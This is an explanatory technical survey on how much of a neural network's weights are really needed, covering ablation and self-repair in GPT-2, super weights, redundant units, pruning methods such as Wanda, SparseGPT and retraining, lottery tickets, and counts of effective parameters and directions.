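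Work from 2026 confirms that self-repair happens but revises the idea that some parts become active only when others fail. In one of Gong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 small processes a text saying that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". Removing three heads that help produce the correct name reduces its lead over the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads increase their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

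To check that the eight heads were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the first three heads and held the eight at their original outputs, which reduced the lead by a further 0.57. They also tested whether their method could identify the eight without a list of them. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ranking by single removals. The evidence for the method is weaker outside this well-studied case. Its ranking agreed with measured repair better than chance in 11 of 12 further tests on other groups of heads, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

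Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is mostly the release of an opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models with between seven and nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the two answers. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of values, from the normal one to the one they have for the opposite statement, and measured what other directions in the network contributed to the right answer. A direction here is a single neuron or a fixed pattern in a weight matrix. They describe its contribution as

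E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the direction works against the right answer in the intact model (−2), supports it when the signal is gone (+1), and supports it more strongly when the signal is reversed (+4). A part that switched on only after a failure would instead stay level at first and then jump.

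Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these sloped against the core. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response checked. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps because replacing a true signal with a false one doesn't necessarily shrink the running sum the way deletion does.

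The evidence covers one kind of question, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The share of opposing directions may therefore be quite different elsewhere. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, many apparent backups are already active in the intact model, and it would be wrong to count them as spare.

### Single weights that ruin a model

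Single removals can greatly overstate harm, as well as understate it because of self-repair. Yu and colleagues (2024) used the term "super weights" for individual weights whose removal raises a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, a loss increase of 8.4 nats, and 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B. Three other models also collapsed.

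The damage looked smaller on a four-option multiple-choice test. OLMo-1B fell to 27 per cent, close to guessing, but OLMo-7B fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. A model that has almost lost the ability to predict text can apparently still rank four given answers.

Subramanian and colleagues found no measurable effect in five further models and concluded that super weights are not universal. However, they chose the weights in those models by size, whereas the original method is based on finding weights that produce unusually large activations. They may therefore have missed super weights in these models.

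A super weight produces a very large activation on almost any text, and the other weights developed alongside it during training. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Without such an activation, later layers get inputs unlike any they had in training, so the super weight itself probably doesn't contain 8.4 nats' worth of knowledge. If we treated the damage from removing each weight as its contribution to the network, a handful of weights would seem to account for nearly all of what a network of seven billion can do.

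### Spare units and copies in wider networks

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to spare capacity when a network gets wider. They distinguish prunable units, which can be removed without changing the output much, from redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of the activations of other units in the same layer. A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose a narrow network has a unit with activation u and an outgoing weight of 1. A wider network could have two copies of it, with outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Together they contribute 5u − 4u = u, but removing the first leaves −4u and removing the second leaves 5u. One copy is enough only if we change its outgoing weight to 1. The fraction of parameters counted as used therefore depends on whether the remaining weights may be adjusted.

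Finding the largest removable set of units is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Casper and colleagues instead removed units at random and estimated how many they could remove, on average, before more than 20 per cent of the network's answers changed. To count redundant units, they calculated how many independent patterns it took to reproduce 95 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations and treated the remaining units as redundant.

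They trained image classifiers and some smaller networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. In all but two cases, the numbers of prunable and redundant units each more than doubled, on average, every time the width doubled. The exceptions were redundant units in one type of image classifier and prunable units in another that had learned random labels. Which kind grew more also depended on how widely the starting weights varied. Among networks that differed only in this respect, some gained mainly prunable units as they widened, while others gained mainly redundant ones.

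Removing units only at random would therefore reveal much less spare capacity in some of these networks than in others, even though all of them kept their accuracy as they grew. The results don't show that all the extra width is wasted. If a network grows from 100 units to 200 and its spare units increase from 20 to 50, its other units still increase from 80 to 150.

### Synthetic lethality in yeast

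Geneticists have tested pairs of genes on a scale that few neural network studies have attempted. Two genes are synthetic lethal if yeast can survive losing either one but dies when it loses both. Such backup is one reason only about a fifth of yeast genes are essential on their own.

To find such pairs, researchers use robots to cross a strain that lacks one gene with thousands of strains that each lack another. They select the offspring that inherited both deletions and measure how large their colonies grow. For essential genes, which they cannot delete, they use weakened versions. Effects on growth usually multiply, so if the single deletions reduce growth to 90 and 80 per cent of normal, the expected growth with both is 72 per cent. The interaction is the difference between the observed and expected growth.

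In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo and colleagues (2016) made more than 23 million yeast double mutants. Yeast's 6,000 or so genes form about 18 million pairs, so they made some pairs more than once. For about 550,000 pairs, the mutants grew worse than expected, as they would if the two genes backed each other up. For about 350,000, they grew better than expected. Most mutants in the first group grew slowly rather than dying. The two groups make up about 5 per cent of all pairs, but that still averages some 300 interactions per gene.

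Even this screen could not detect dependencies that appear only when three or more genes are missing. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a dependency of this kind in two language models, the versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about one and three billion weights. Disabling any one, two or three of a set of four critical neurons did only mild damage, but disabling all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Testing every neuron and every pair would not have revealed this. A network with 100,000 neurons has about 4 × 10¹⁸ sets of four, so a search has to start from good candidates.

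### Choosing groups and stating bounds

The most promising groups to remove together are those that the network's activations and connections already suggest:

- Parts with nearly the same activations, which may be copies.
- Parts that make large and opposite contributions to the same target, which may cancel out.
- An important part together with each part whose effect grows after its removal.
- Random groups of increasing size, to detect backups that the other choices miss.

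The researcher then removes, in small batches, the parts that still look dispensable, and measures the remaining parts again after each batch. Wang (2026) recalculates the scores this way in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* because each removal can change which remaining neurons are redundant. If removing a batch raises the loss above the tolerance, the researcher restores that batch and tries a different one.

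The results give a range, not a single percentage, and the range depends on the question. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. Removing any one of 120 neurons has an effect above the tolerance when the rest of the network is intact. Removing any one of another 90 has such an effect only after other neurons are gone, and 50 more have no route to the output. At least 21 per cent of the neurons then matter, alone or in combination, because the tests found effects for 210 of them. At most 95 per cent do, because 50 cannot affect the output.

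If a researcher can remove 400 of 1,000 neurons together without exceeding the tolerance, at most 60 per cent are needed. This upper bound still holds if a better search later finds a smaller set that suffices.

A lower bound is harder to establish. Suppose the researcher finds 150 groups of neurons with no members in common, and removing any one group pushes the loss past the tolerance. If no further removal can repair that damage, a sufficient set must include at least one neuron from each group, or 15 per cent of the layer. This condition fails for a cancelling pair such as B-plus and B-minus, because removing the second neuron repairs the damage from removing the first. The researcher should therefore look for such repairs, starting with neurons that have opposite effects, and report that the 15 per cent bound holds only if there are none.

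## Pruning to the smallest set of weights that suffices

Pruning extends the search for a sufficient set from the neurons of one layer to all the weights of a network. If a set of weights keeps the loss within the tolerance, the network needs at most that share of its weights. For language models, published upper limits range from about half of the weights to a few per cent. Much of this variation arises because studies differ in how much loss they tolerate and whether they let the remaining weights change.

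### Why a search gives only an upper limit

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result as the network with the lowest loss among all those with at most K non-zero weights. The size of the smallest sufficient set is then the smallest K for which this loss is within the tolerance. There are far too many combinations of weights to try them all. Meta's Llama 2 13B, for example, has 12.7 billion weights in its attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the number of ways to choose half of them has about 3.8 billion digits.

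Pruning algorithms remove weights in an order that looks sensible, but this can leave more weights than necessary. Suppose one weight can do a job alone, and two others can do it together. An algorithm may remove the single weight first, because the other two still do the job. It then can't remove either of those, so it reports two necessary weights when one would have been enough.

A pruning run can fail even when a sufficient set of that size exists. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove 90 per cent of the weights of Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 1,369. With ALPS, which spends longer searching for the best weights to keep in each layer, it rose only to 232. Both pruned models were useless, but the difference shows that much of the damage under SparseGPT came from the algorithm rather than from having too few weights.

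### Scoring weights and adjusting the others

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it ignores the inputs that the weights multiply. A weight of 0.2 on an input of typical size 10 contributes more to a neuron than a weight of 0.8 on an input of typical size 1.

Wanda takes the inputs into account. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, give its score for the weight from input j to neuron i as

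|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖, the norm of the input, is the square root of the sum of its squares over a sample of text. A typical sample has 128 passages. Removing the weight changes the neuron's output by W_ij times the input at every token, and the squares of these changes add up to the square of the score. Within each neuron, Wanda therefore removes the weights that would each disturb the output least if nothing else changed.

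Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor to Optimal Brain Damage, also adjusts the weights that remain. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, give the cost of removing weight q, and the best change to the others, as

cost = w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

change = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹.

H is a matrix whose entry for each pair of inputs is the sum of their products over the sample text, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, changing the weight on one can compensate for most of the effect of removing the weight on the other.

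Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂. Each input has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If we average over the text rather than sum, H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The diagonal entries of its inverse are 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

- If we remove the weight on x₁ and change nothing else, the error is 2x₁, with a mean square of 4.
- If we also raise the weight on x₂ by 0.9 × 2, from 1 to 2.8, the error is 2x₁ − 1.8x₂. Its mean square is 4 + 3.24 − 6.48 = 0.76, which is 19 per cent of 4.

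In general, adjusting the remaining weights reduces the error from pruning to a fraction 1 − r² of what it was, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, 75 per cent of the error remains, and at 0.99, 2 per cent remains. With thousands of inputs, many weights can help compensate.

Applying the exact method to a language model would take too much computation, because every removal changes the inverse used for the next one. SparseGPT simplifies the method by treating each weight matrix separately, working through its columns from left to right, and adjusting only the columns it has not yet reached to compensate for each removal. This lets all the rows share one calculation, but few weights are left to compensate for removals in the last columns.

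Su and Wang tested whether the pruning order matters by starting with the columns where they expected the largest errors. In one attention matrix of Llama 2 7B with 90 per cent of its weights removed, the relative error in the output was 0.50 with magnitude pruning, 0.36 with Wanda and 0.24 with SparseGPT. Reordering the columns reduced the error to 0.18. In the whole Llama 3 8B model, reordering lowered perplexity from 203 to 172 at 80 per cent sparsity but raised it slightly at 60 per cent.

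Kong and colleagues modified SparseGPT so that, for some of the matrices, it mainly preserves the differences between a layer's outputs on different inputs instead of the outputs themselves. For Llama 2 13B at 65 per cent sparsity, this lowered the perplexity from 8.41 to 7.54. Both changes improved the result without retraining, so the older figures overstated how many weights these models needed.

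### What may happen to the remaining weights

These methods answer different questions, because they allow different changes to the weights they keep.

- **As the network stands:** which weights suffice if we only set the others to zero? Magnitude pruning and Wanda give upper limits for this.
- **After adjustment:** which weights suffice if they may change to imitate the original layers? SparseGPT and ALPS give upper limits for this.
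- **After retraining:** which weights suffice if they may change in whatever way lowers the loss on a large amount of text?

Allowing more changes to the remaining weights can shrink the smallest sufficient set but never enlarge it, because keeping the old values is always an option. In the example above, the mean square of the neuron's output is 4 + 1 + 3.6 = 8.6, so a tolerance of 10 per cent allows an error of 0.86. Without adjustment, removing the weight on x₁ gives an error of 4 and removing the one on x₂ gives an error of 1, so both are needed. With adjustment, the errors fall to 0.76 and 0.19, and either weight is enough.

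A limit found by retraining therefore describes a new network that inherited some of the old one's weights.

### Half of the weights, at what tolerance?

Randrianantenaina and colleagues published a comparison of methods in October 2026 that covers all three questions. Unpruned, Llama 2 13B has a perplexity of 4.88 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Pruning it with SparseGPT raises its perplexity to 6.02 at 50 per cent sparsity, 8.25 at 60, 19.65 at 70 and 94.64 at 80. The rise in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new perplexity to the old, so at 50 per cent sparsity it is ln(6.02/4.88) = 0.21 nats.

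The table gives these rises for five methods. ETAPS, the paper's own method, removes weights gradually while retraining the model on about 67 million tokens.

| Method | Remaining weights | 50% removed | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.88 | 3.80 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Wanda | Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2.23 | 5.44 | 8.3 |
| SparseGPT | Adjusted | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 2.96 | 5.58 |
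| ALPS | Adjusted | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 2.06 | 3.90 |
| ETAPS | Retrained | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.28 |

At 50 per cent sparsity, Wanda, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged, does about as well on this test as the methods that adjust or retrain them. The gap widens quickly at higher sparsity, and at 80 per cent the loss rises by 5.44 nats with Wanda but by only 0.89 with retraining.

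As with Llama 2 7B, whether half of the model is redundant depends on the tolerance. At 50 per cent sparsity, SparseGPT's result narrowly fails a tolerance of 0.2 nats, but ALPS's passes. Every result in the table fails a tolerance of 0.05 nats, and the comparison then gives no upper limit because it didn't include any sparsity below 50 per cent.

A rise of 0.21 nats is small compared with what the model learned in training. Guessing evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.37 nats, and the intact Llama 2 13B has a loss of 1.59, so the rise is 2.4 per cent of that improvement. But it is nearly twice the gap between the intact 13B model and Llama 2 7B, which is 0.11 nats. Llama 2 7B has about as many weights as the half-pruned 13B model, so a model that Meta trained at that size from the start predicts this text better than half of the larger one.

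The choice of test text also matters. Randrianantenaina and colleagues also tested the models on C4, the collection of web pages that supplied the retraining text. On C4, ETAPS at 50 per cent sparsity raised the 13B model's loss by 0.10 nats, half as much as SparseGPT did. Some of the benefit of retraining may therefore be specific to text like C4.

### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models don't all respond to pruning in the same way. Jang, Lee and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026) and Su and Wang also used SparseGPT to prune several of them. The table shows the results at 70 per cent sparsity.

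| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in nats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.93 | 20.43 | 1.08 | Jang and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 5.32 | 21.48 | 1.40 | Su and Wang |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 26.02 | 1.56 | Jang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 40.48 | 1.89 | Su and Wang |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.71 | 65.97 | 2.02 | Randrianantenaina and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.81 | 68.92 | 2.18 | Randrianantenaina and colleagues |

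The measurements seem reliable, because all three groups tested Llama 2 7B and got rises of between 1.56 and 1.62 nats. The rise is larger for Llama 3 8B and smallest of all for Qwen3-8B, which counts against a simple rule that longer training puts more weights to use. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. The families divide text into tokens differently, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B is too large to dismiss for that reason.

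A model's size doesn't determine how well it tolerates pruning either. Kong and colleagues pruned models with up to 405 billion weights. At 50 per cent sparsity, SparseGPT raised the loss of Llama 2 70B by 0.20 nats and that of Llama 3.1 405B by 0.66. However, the intact 405B model has a perplexity of just 1.34 on the test articles, so it has probably memorised many of them. If so, much of the increase in its loss may come from forgetting them, which is a poor measure of its performance on new text.

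Kong and colleagues tested the models on longer passages and chose the weights using other WikiText articles, while the groups in the table used C4. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those in the tables, even for the same model and algorithm. For example, removing half of Llama 2 13B with SparseGPT raised the loss by 0.16 nats under their conditions instead of 0.21.

### Differences between kinds of weight matrix

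In Llama models, each block of neurons has three matrices. The gate and up matrices compute the activations from the input, and the down matrix writes the result back. Kong and colleagues pruned one kind of matrix at a time in Llama 2 7B, removing two of every four neighbouring weights. Some hardware runs this pattern fast, but it damages the model more than choosing freely which half of the weights to remove.

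| Part pruned | Share of the model's weights | Rise with Wanda | Rise with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 22.3% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Up | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Down | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 33.1% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| All of these | 100% | 0.72 | 0.47 |

With Wanda, attention looks much more sensitive than the rest. With SparseGPT, it is only slightly more sensitive for its size, so adjusting the remaining attention weights can apparently make up for much of the damage. Under SparseGPT, the four separate increases in loss sum to 0.32 nats, but pruning everything at once increases it by 0.47, as we would expect from self-repair.

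Randrianantenaina and colleagues ranked every weight in the model on a single list, scoring each by its size times the average size of its gradient. In Llama 2 13B at 90 per cent sparsity, the share of weights that survived ranged from 0.1 per cent in one key matrix to 44.6 per cent in the down matrix of the third layer. In half of the matrices, 6 per cent or less of the weights survived.

The share of weights that survives in one matrix is weak evidence of how much the original model used that matrix, because two very different distributions of surviving weights can work about equally well. When the researchers pruned every matrix of Llama 2 7B by the same 90 per cent, the perplexity was 20.88, compared with 20.98 for the single list, which left the key matrix nearly empty. On C4, the single list did better at every sparsity they tested.

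### What retraining adds

Han and colleagues achieved their ninefold reduction of AlexNet by removing small weights, retraining the rest, and repeating both steps. Pruning only once before retraining achieved a fivefold reduction. The same network thus seemed to need 11 or 20 per cent of its weights, depending on the pruning schedule.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether the remaining weights could have learned the task without the others. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained the smaller network. In several image classifiers, they found subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the weights that learned as quickly and as accurately as the full network. The same subnetworks did worse when they were trained from new random starting values.

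They hypothesize that a large untrained network contains such subnetworks, called "winning tickets", and that training a large network works partly because it is likely to contain one. The hypothesis concerns what a network needs in order to learn. The full trained network may still use most of its other weights, since training adjusted all of them together.

Jang and colleagues directly measured the effect of retraining on pruned language models. They pruned Llama 2 7B with older methods, then retrained the remaining weights on 524 million tokens without changing which weights were pruned. They also tried BEST, their own gradual method. The table gives the perplexities on WikiText, where the unpruned model has 5.47.

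| Weights removed | Magnitude | Magnitude, then retraining | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then retraining | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44,000 | 7.72 | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | Failed | 13.18 | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 170,000 | 20.52 | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | Failed | 50.40 | Failed | 35.53 | 19.67 |

At 70 per cent sparsity, magnitude pruning leaves a model worse than one that assigns every token equal probability. After both are retrained, it is marginally better than a model pruned with SparseGPT, which chooses weights much more carefully. So the 30 per cent of weights that suffice after retraining need not be the ones that mattered most in the original model. At 95 and 99 per cent sparsity, the initial choice of weights makes more difference.

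Gradual pruning helps most at these high sparsities. BEST and ETAPS both follow the schedule

s = S × (1 − (1 − t)³),

where S is the final sparsity, t is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed, and s is the sparsity at that point. With a target of 90 per cent, the model has already lost 78.75 per cent of its weights halfway through, and the later removals are small. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues removed 90 per cent in one step instead, using the same amount of retraining, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B was 34.17 instead of 20.98. Four steps were enough to bring it down to 22.04. At 50 per cent sparsity, a single step did slightly better.

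They also ran their gradual schedule without retraining. Perplexity at 90 per cent sparsity was then 463, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the result. When they retrained, they changed up to 80 million of the model's about 6.5 billion weights. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences as small as the one at 50 per cent may be due to chance.

The amount of retraining strongly affects the estimate. With 67 million tokens, Jang and colleagues' method raised the loss by 0.83 nats at 70 per cent sparsity and 1.24 at 90. With 524 million tokens from a broader collection, it raised the loss by 0.90 nats at 95 per cent and 1.28 at 99. If an increase of one nat is acceptable, the network needs at most 30 per cent of its weights with the smaller amount of retraining and 5 per cent with the larger, considering only the sparsities they tested. One nat is a generous tolerance, and mathematical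 reasoning can deteriorate much more sharply than perplexity.

Jang and colleagues also compared pruned models with unpruned models that have roughly as many non-zero weights. OPT-1.3B at 90.5 per cent sparsity had a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for the intact OPT-125M. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67 per cent sparsity had a perplexity of 12.03, compared with 12.87 for the intact Qwen2.5-0.5B. The pruned models did better, but only by 0.07 to 0.09 nats. The performance of a heavily pruned and retrained model may therefore reflect what a network of that size can learn more than what the original was using. The remaining weights still retain something useful from the original training, since 524 million tokens would be far too few to train such a model from scratch.

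### Whether wider networks use their extra weights

If a task required a fixed number of weights, a larger network would need a smaller share of its weights. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested this by training image classifiers of different widths. They repeatedly removed the smallest 2 per cent of the weights in each layer and measured the accuracy, without retraining. They call the weights left when accuracy has dropped by 5 per cent the core, and the core's share of all the weights the effective density.

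The table shows the averages for simple networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained to the same loss. The last column gives the density we would expect if the core stayed the same size as at standard width.

| Width | Weights | Effective density | Weights in the core | Expected density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times standard | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 0.5 times | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
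| Standard | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 | 43.3% |
| 2 times | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5 times | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 | 6.0% |

The widest network has a core of about 622,000 weights, although the narrowest can do the task about as well with 17,000. The density falls as the network widens, but far less than it would if the core stayed the same size. In three other sets of experiments, on colour photographs, doubling the standard width changed the density from 43.0 to 36.4 per cent, from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent, and from 53.1 to 54.4 per cent.

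Schoots and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that weights that start small stay small and unimportant. Networks of every width start with the same proportion of small weights, so they would also end with similar densities. To test this, they compared the smallest 40 per cent of weights before and after training. By chance, the two groups would share 16 per cent of a layer's weights. In the widest digit networks, they shared only 3 to 5 per cent in the first two layers, which counts against the explanation. In one type of photograph classifier, the overlap was well above chance in every layer, so starting values may matter there.

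Another possibility is that wide networks learn a different function, which takes more weights to compute. The researchers recorded which test images each network classified correctly. These sets of images were similar among the widest digit networks and varied a great deal among the narrowest. The photograph classifiers showed no clear pattern by width. The comparison is crude because all the digit networks were over 90 per cent accurate, so their results could differ on only a few images.

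Each unit in a wider network may also have a narrower function, whereas a unit in a small network has to serve several. Schoots and colleagues leave this question open, and the evidence is indirect. Earlier work by another researcher found that widening a network made its units more selective under two training methods but had mixed effects under the method used for the digit networks.

Another possibility is that the extra weights do no new work, because a wider network may have several copies of a unit that share its work. As with the two copies discussed earlier, one is enough only if we are allowed to change its outgoing weight. Schoots and colleagues didn't adjust the remaining weights, so their test would count all the copies as part of the core. This explanation fits Casper and colleagues' finding that wider networks have more redundant units.

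Magnitude pruning may add to the overestimate, because it can remove small weights that matter and keep large ones that don't. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that this method is unlikely to find the best subnetwork. Repeating their experiment while adjusting the remaining weights after each removal would help separate the explanations. If the core then stayed about the same size at every width, the wider networks would mostly be spreading the same work over more weights.

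## Counting directions and bits instead of individual weights

A wide network may depend on every one of its weights and still do only what a narrow network can, because it spreads the same work over more weights. A count of necessary weights doesn't show this, so researchers also count independent directions of change and the bits of information that the weights store.

### Two weights, one direction

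Consider a model that multiplies its input by the sum of two weights:

f = (w₁ + w₂)x.

Suppose a model multiplies its input x by the sum of two weights. The correct output is 2x, and training has left both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero halves the output, so the model uses both. But raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) use a sum of parameters in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* to illustrate that a parameter count can have little to do with a model's statistical behaviour.

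The curvature of the loss makes this precise. If the loss is half the squared error and the average of x² is 1, the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Its curvature matrix, the Hessian, has one entry for every pair of weights, and here all four entries are 1. Any such matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 2 for the direction in which both weights rise together and 0 for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The model therefore needs both weights but only one of the two directions, and it would still need only one direction if the sum had 1,000 weights.

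### How many parameters the data determine

In a real network, many eigenvalues are small without being exactly zero, so the count needs a rule for small ones. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, takes the rule from weight decay. He treats the decay as a prior, an assumption before training that the weights are probably close to zero. The effective number of parameters is then the sum, over all directions, of

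k/(k + a),

where k is the eigenvalue of the training error in that direction and a is the strength of the prior. Each term lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 where the data determine the weights and close to 0 where the prior does. MacKay's *Bayesian interpolation* (1992) credits the underlying framework to Gull and Skilling.

The table shows this calculation for a network with five weights. The last column is for ten times as much data of the same kind, which makes every eigenvalue ten times as large because the training error is a sum over the examples.

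| Eigenvalue k | Term if a = 1 | Term if a = 10 | Term if a = 1, with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number | 2.50 | 1.59 | 3.40 |

MacKay's number for the same five weights ranges from 1.6 to 3.4 parameters, even if the network computes the same function each time. It measures how much the data determine the weights, so a percentage based on it means little without the amount of data and the strength of the prior.

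Maddox and colleagues studied flat directions in a network small enough to analyse completely, with 2,181 parameters that classified 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. The loss looked constant when they moved the weights within the 2,000 least determined directions. When they shifted the weights by about 10 units, half the length of the whole weight vector, in the 500 flattest directions, the network still gave every point the same label. A shift of only 0.1 in the three sharpest directions changed the classification substantially. Even in the flat directions, a large enough shift eventually raised the loss.

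About 92 per cent of this network's directions were therefore free near its trained values. A direction can mix all the weights, so this doesn't mean that 92 per cent of them could be deleted.

Making a network wider doesn't necessarily add sharp directions. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the largest eigenvalues stayed much the same when the hidden layer of a digit classifier, trained on the same 1,000 images, grew from 10 units to 70. Maddox and colleagues even found that, once image classifiers were wide enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, wider ones had fewer effective parameters. However, they used only 100 eigenvalues per network, which limited each network's total to 100. They expected the remaining eigenvalues to contribute little, but ten million directions, each with an eigenvalue one thousandth of *a*,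 would add about 10,000 to the total.

### Training in a random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) popularised a different way of counting directions. The researcher gives a network random starting weights θ₀ and picks d random directions. Training may then adjust only d numbers, one for each direction, so the weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where the columns of P are the random directions and z holds the d adjustable numbers. The researcher repeats this with larger values of d until the network performs well enough, for example 90 per cent as well as with ordinary training. The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension.

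A small d can be enough when the set of solutions has many dimensions. If a task puts ten independent linear conditions on 1,000 weights, the solutions form a 990-dimensional set. A random 10-dimensional subspace will almost certainly meet that set, while a 9-dimensional one will almost certainly miss it. The 2018 paper includes a toy problem with an intrinsic dimension of 10, and random-subspace training first solved it at d = 10.

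*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applied the method to two kinds of network that solve differential equations. With only ten adjustable numbers, both reached the same loss as the full network, although training took longer.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value depends on the tolerance and on the training method, since training may fail to find a suitable solution even when the subspace contains one. It also compares random subspaces with magnitude pruning followed by retraining, and the pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable numbers. So the intrinsic dimension isn't the smallest number of parameters that can do the task, because random directions aren't chosen to suit the task and some are wasted.

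Like the lottery ticket experiments, the method starts from an untrained network. It measures how many adjustable numbers a network of a given design needs to learn a task, but a normally trained network may use far more.

### The directions a trained network relies on

Matveev and colleagues apply the idea to networks that have already been trained. They compare an altered network with the original through the behavioural loss,

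L = (1/2n) × sum over n inputs of ‖altered output − original output‖².

This loss is zero for the unaltered network and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and its curvature describes the effect of small changes. The method has four steps:

- Calculate the curvature matrix of the behavioural loss and rank its directions from sharpest to flattest.
- Move all the weights back to a reference point, which is either zero or their values before training.
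- Restore the trained weights along the k sharpest directions only.
- Find the smallest k that brings performance within the tolerance.

This k is called the behavioural recovery rank. For f = (w₁ + w₂)x with both weights at 1, the rank is 1, because restoring the weights from zero along the single sharp direction brings both back to 1.

In the imitation experiments, the "teacher" network had ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and random weights. "Student" networks with between 3 and 20 hidden units learned from 2,048 examples. Each hidden unit in a student has 21 weights: ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights. At most 20 of the 21 directions can affect the output, because doubling a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

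Each neuron added up to the teacher's width brought 10.8 needed directions (about half of its weights), and each neuron beyond that width brought only 1.7 (8 per cent). Matveev and colleagues also used the data to estimate where this growth slowed, without using the teacher's width. Their best estimate was 9.5 hidden units, with a 90 per cent interval from 8.6 to 11.3. The true width was 10, so the method recovered a known answer, which few measures of used capacity have done.

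The number of weights left after pruning showed no such change, whether the researchers removed small weights, low-saliency weights, or whole neurons. They suggest that the spare capacity lies in directions that mix many weights, so pruning can't easily remove it. Ranking the directions by their estimated effect on the output, instead of by curvature alone, roughly halved the recovery rank, so the original figures were upper limits too.

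Part of the gap, though, arose because the remaining weights weren't adjusted after pruning. When Matveev and colleagues recalculated the best output weights after each removal, the number of parameters left after removing whole neurons no longer grew with the student's width. The wide students apparently did have spare neurons, but each supplied part of a contribution that fewer neurons could have made, as two copies of a unit can. The other two pruning methods still left more weights in wider students.

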